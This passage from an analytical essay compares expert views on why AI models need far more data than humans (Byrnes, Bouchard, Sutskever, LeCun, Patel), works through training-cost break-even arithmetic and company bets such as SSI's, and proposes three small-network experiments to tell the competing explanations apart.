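Byrnes and Bouchard both think that something fundamental is missing, and their date ranges overlap. They disagree mostly about how dangerous finding it would be. The LessWrong essay on data efficiency presented their conclusions as nearly opposite, but Byrnes replied that their views sounded compatible.

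In his essay, Samuel Knoche rejects the shared premise. He thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, small models and plentiful text, and that known methods such as world models, replay and better use of existing text can close most of the rest. Most of these methods save data by using more computation, so he expects uneven progress and expensive training. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

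Knoche's forecast requires ordinary data savings to close the gap, and for text they don't yet. Suppose a brain-sized model cuts the data needed by a factor of 4, repeating the text cuts it by another factor of 4, practice on patterns cuts it by a factor of 1.6, and these savings multiply. The smallest estimate of the gap would fall from 58,000-fold to about 2,300-fold. Knoche could reply that a child's experience of the world replaces much of the missing text, but experiments with pictures have found little sign of that.

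The disagreement matters for regulation. If Byrnes is right about hardware, tens of thousands of groups could train a human-level AI, and governments would achieve little by monitoring large data centres. The essay estimates that training would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card can provide, in which case monitoring large data centres would still be worthwhile.

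Sutskever's forecast is closest to a pure common-cause view. In November 2025 he told Patel that about 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was beginning. He said that making models a hundred times larger would improve them but not transform them. He expects the decisive advance to be a learning principle that humans already use.

Sutskever's premise is that evolution probably doesn't explain how quickly people learn mathematics and coding. Even if he is right, the explanation need not be a single principle, because a general expectation that problems have separable parts would also help with algebra, as would years of school. Sutskever also mentioned another possible obstacle, that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

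LeCun blames a more specific cause, the lack of a model of the physical world. Dina reports that he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. His forecast that language models will not reach real intelligence assumes that reasoning in general requires such a model. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that handling objects requires one. World models have helped robots and game-playing programs, while adding pictures to training has barely changed what small language models learn from text.

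### When the cause matters for the economy

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI companies can earn a lot without solving data efficiency. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model can do the reading in parallel on thousands of chips, and the company can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

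The number of tasks needed to recover the cost of training is

training cost / (cost of a person per task − cost of running the model per task)

Suppose a company spends $20 million training a model to do a task for which a person charges $40 each time, and running the model costs $1 each time. The company breaks even after about 513,000 tasks. If the model needed a hundredth of the data and training cost a hundredth as much, the company would break even after about 5,100.

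Automating a task that people do millions of times a year pays off in both cases. For a task done 20,000 times a year, breaking even takes almost 26 years in the first case and about three months in the second. Over 26 years, the task may change and the training may go out of date. Better data efficiency would therefore matter most for small, specialised and fast-changing work. The LessWrong essay reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that even a permanent hundred-fold data gap would not prevent rapid automation of common work.

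Patel's doubts concern work that nobody can prepare for in advance. He thinks software engineers deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data, and says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now. But his main reason is that AI will make engineers more useful, so he could win the bet even if models became good at unfamiliar problems.

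Robotics is a better example of an industry held back by a data gap. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the arm itself can do useful work. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, yet robots still can't do complex, open-ended jobs. Text was already on the internet when companies began training language models, but somebody has to produce each hour of robot data. A method that needed much less data would be worth far more in robotics than in office work, and it would matter a great deal whether the same method also improved recombination.

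### If AI systems find the missing piece

According to Patel, the leading laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. This could shorten every wait in the example. If AI systems triple the pace of research after three years, the median wait for one team to solve a common cause falls from 4.3 to 3.4 years, and the median wait for three teams to solve three separate causes falls from 9.7 to 5.2 years. Faster research saves more time when more is left to discover, so separate causes would become less of an obstacle.

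The plan works only if models can do this research while they still have the limitations. The work suits them in some ways, because programs can run many small experiments and score the results automatically, and a laboratory would need to succeed only once. But the most useful result, a new learning principle, would by definition be unlike the methods in the training data, so poor generalisation might hinder models most in finding it.

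Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines or programming libraries. Bouchard thinks people must first invent an AI that can invent things. Both arguments assume that invention requires the missing ability, which isn't obvious, because human researchers have sometimes invented things by trying a thousand variations of known methods. One reader of the LessWrong essay expects human-level AI even without the missing discovery, as models grow from about ten trillion connections to a quadrillion. The reader thinks such an AI would still learn deep skills slowly, so it wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence.

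### How earlier predictions turned out

Several people have predicted that one of these limitations would stop or severely restrict progress. Bender and Koller, for example, argued that their hypothetical octopus would reveal its lack of understanding when someone needed practical help. Chatbots now give such help, so any grounding they still lack isn't necessary for it.

Another worry was that developers would run out of text. Bouchard said the supply was nearly exhausted, and Sutskever told Patel that pretraining would eventually run out of data. Companies responded by producing more data, and models kept improving.

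Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that more researchers should follow the example of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests. Scores on those tests rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. Practice on similar puzzles may explain much of the rise, but the rise is still hard to reconcile with Bouchard's claim that language models have made no progress on generalisation.

Reliability has been a more lasting problem. In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that unreliability would be the most likely reason if language models had disappointing economic effects. He compared them to his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but still had a long way to go. Bouchard argues that each further step, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes so much more data that it is often out of reach. Waymo's cars nevertheless drive themselves on public roads, so for at least one valuable task a company was willing to pay for the extra steps.

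These predictions were least accurate where companies could write, buy or simulate more data, and have been more accurate for robots. There are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that a limitation more often makes progress harder than prevents it, and that how much harder depends on how easily someone can produce the missing data.

### What to fund under each answer

If there is a common cause, the best investment is a broad search for new ways of learning. Sutskever thinks such a search needs less computing power than people assume. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he says is equivalent to about two of today's. He thinks the field is short of ideas because scaling led everyone to work on the same thing.

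*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a testable proposal to train extremely large networks with an extremely high learning rate, so each training step changes the connections far more than usual. Such a network should memorise little and perform badly until near the end of training, then settle on a solution that generalises well, using less data and computation than current methods. If that is right, a company that stops unpromising runs early would not discover that the method works.

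Separate causes would call for three programmes:

- **Structure.** Researchers would build networks that represent objects separately, or train them on tasks varied enough to make recombination worthwhile.
- **Embodiment.** They would collect data from robots that can see, touch and move, and train world models on it.
- **Data.** They would get more from each example by replaying it, rewriting it or choosing it more carefully.

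Each programme could succeed without the others and would be useful by itself. The danger is spreading researchers too thinly, as in the row of the table where one team takes 16.5 years.

If the limitations form a causal chain, the first one deserves most of the research funding. The best-supported chain runs from poor recombination to the need for large amounts of data, so work on structure that helps models recombine what they have learned should also reduce the data they need. Rewriting old documents to produce more training text would reduce the need for new documents, but it wouldn't teach a model to recombine what it has learned.

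Byrnes concludes from the common-cause view that researchers should work on controlling brain-like AI now. If one discovery could lead to superintelligence within two years, they would have little time afterwards to learn how to control it. He also regards the search for the learning method as part of the danger. The LessWrong essay predicts a slower transition but also recommends that safety researchers pay more attention to systems that plan and learn inside a world model. A funder who thinks a common cause is likely therefore has a reason to support safety research before anyone finds the learning method.

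### What companies are betting on

The largest companies are mostly betting on data, and the industry that supplies it earns billions of dollars a year, according to Patel. This strategy doesn't depend on any theory of why models need so much data, and it can keep covering its costs while researchers look for something better.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, is betting on a single principle. He told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion, was concentrating on research and had not yet decided how to make money. He compares its first superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and who would become a programmer or a doctor through practice after release.

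Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI's entire funding. Sutskever replied that larger rivals divide their computing power among many projects, and that a company doing something different doesn't need the largest experiment to prove its idea. This is plausible for a first demonstration, but as Patel noted, the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had validated it at larger and larger scales.

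Outsiders can't judge the idea itself. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that even SSI's investors had seen little of its research. Its valuation had still risen more than six-fold within months, from $5 billion in September 2024. In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, found that SSI had released no model, product or paper. Despite a rumour that SSI would launch a model in August, FutureSearch gave only an 8% chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that nothing would appear by the end of 2028. Bouchard suspects that SSI is secretive partly because it has no outstanding ideas that its rivals lack, but a company with such an idea could be just as secretive.

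LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is developing AI based on world models. Its success would not by itself confirm a common cause. If its systems handled unfamiliar objects well but still needed as much text to learn a language, that would be evidence for separate causes.

SSI and LeCun's company have together raised about $4 billion based on different diagnoses of AI's limitations. Experiments with small networks could test parts of both for a tiny fraction of that amount.

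### Three experiments that could tell the answers apart

To test two repairs in every combination, researchers would train four groups of ten networks. Each network would have about 500 million connections and train on 100 million words, and all would get the same simulated scenes with written descriptions. Two groups would first practise on invented languages whose words keep changing meaning. The other two would practise equally long on languages with fixed meanings, which they could memorise. In each pair, one group would get correct descriptions of the scenes. For the other group, three-quarters of the descriptions would be wrong, which earlier work suggests would weaken grounding without destroying it.

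The researchers would then measure accuracy on new combinations of familiar words and on questions about what happens next in a new scene, as well as the number of examples needed to learn a new word. The last measure matters because a model could get better at combining words without learning each word from fewer examples.

| Answer | Effect of practice with changing meanings | Effect of correct descriptions |
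|---|---|---|
| Common cause: missing assumptions | All three measures improve | Mainly the questions about scenes improve |
| Chain from grounding to the other two | Mainly new combinations improve | All three improve |
| Chain from recombination to data efficiency | New combinations improve, and new words take fewer examples | Only the questions about scenes improve |
| Separate causes | Only new combinations improve | Only the questions about scenes improve |

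If practice with changing meanings doesn't improve recombination, or correct descriptions don't improve answers about scenes, the repair has failed, and the other measures in that column can't show whether the limitations share a cause.

**Acting or watching.** This experiment would test whether learning without action is the common cause. Each network in one group would control a robot arm in a simulated kitchen for 1,000 hours, choosing every movement. Each network in a second group would receive a recording of one of those runs, including the movements. A third group would get the same recordings without the movements. The researchers would then test how well all three groups predict the results of movements that none of the networks had tried, how well they follow familiar instructions applied to different objects, and how many demonstrations they need to learn a new task.

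If learners have to choose their own actions, the first group should do best on all three tests. If they only need data showing which action led to which result, as the success of Dreamer 4 suggests, the first two groups should be about equal and well ahead of the third. If a lack of action weakens only physical prediction, the groups should differ on the first test and hardly at all on the other two. If missing assumptions are the cause, all three groups should do poorly when familiar instructions apply to different objects.

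**Matched models.** The third experiment would train 60 networks with the same number of connections, the same 100 million words and the same amount of computation. They would differ only in design and training method, such as the learning rate and whether they predict the next word or fill in hidden ones. If the same networks tended to do well at recombination, physical questions and learning new words, differences in size or data couldn't be the reason, so the tendency would have to come from something else they share.

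If the three limitations share a common cause, all three scores should be clearly correlated. If recombination affects data efficiency, those two scores should be correlated, and if the causes are separate, the correlations should be near zero. With 60 networks, a measured correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.59, which would rule out zero but not measure the link precisely. The networks with high learning rates would also give a first indication of whether the catapulting idea works, though a failure would not refute it, because the idea concerns far larger networks.
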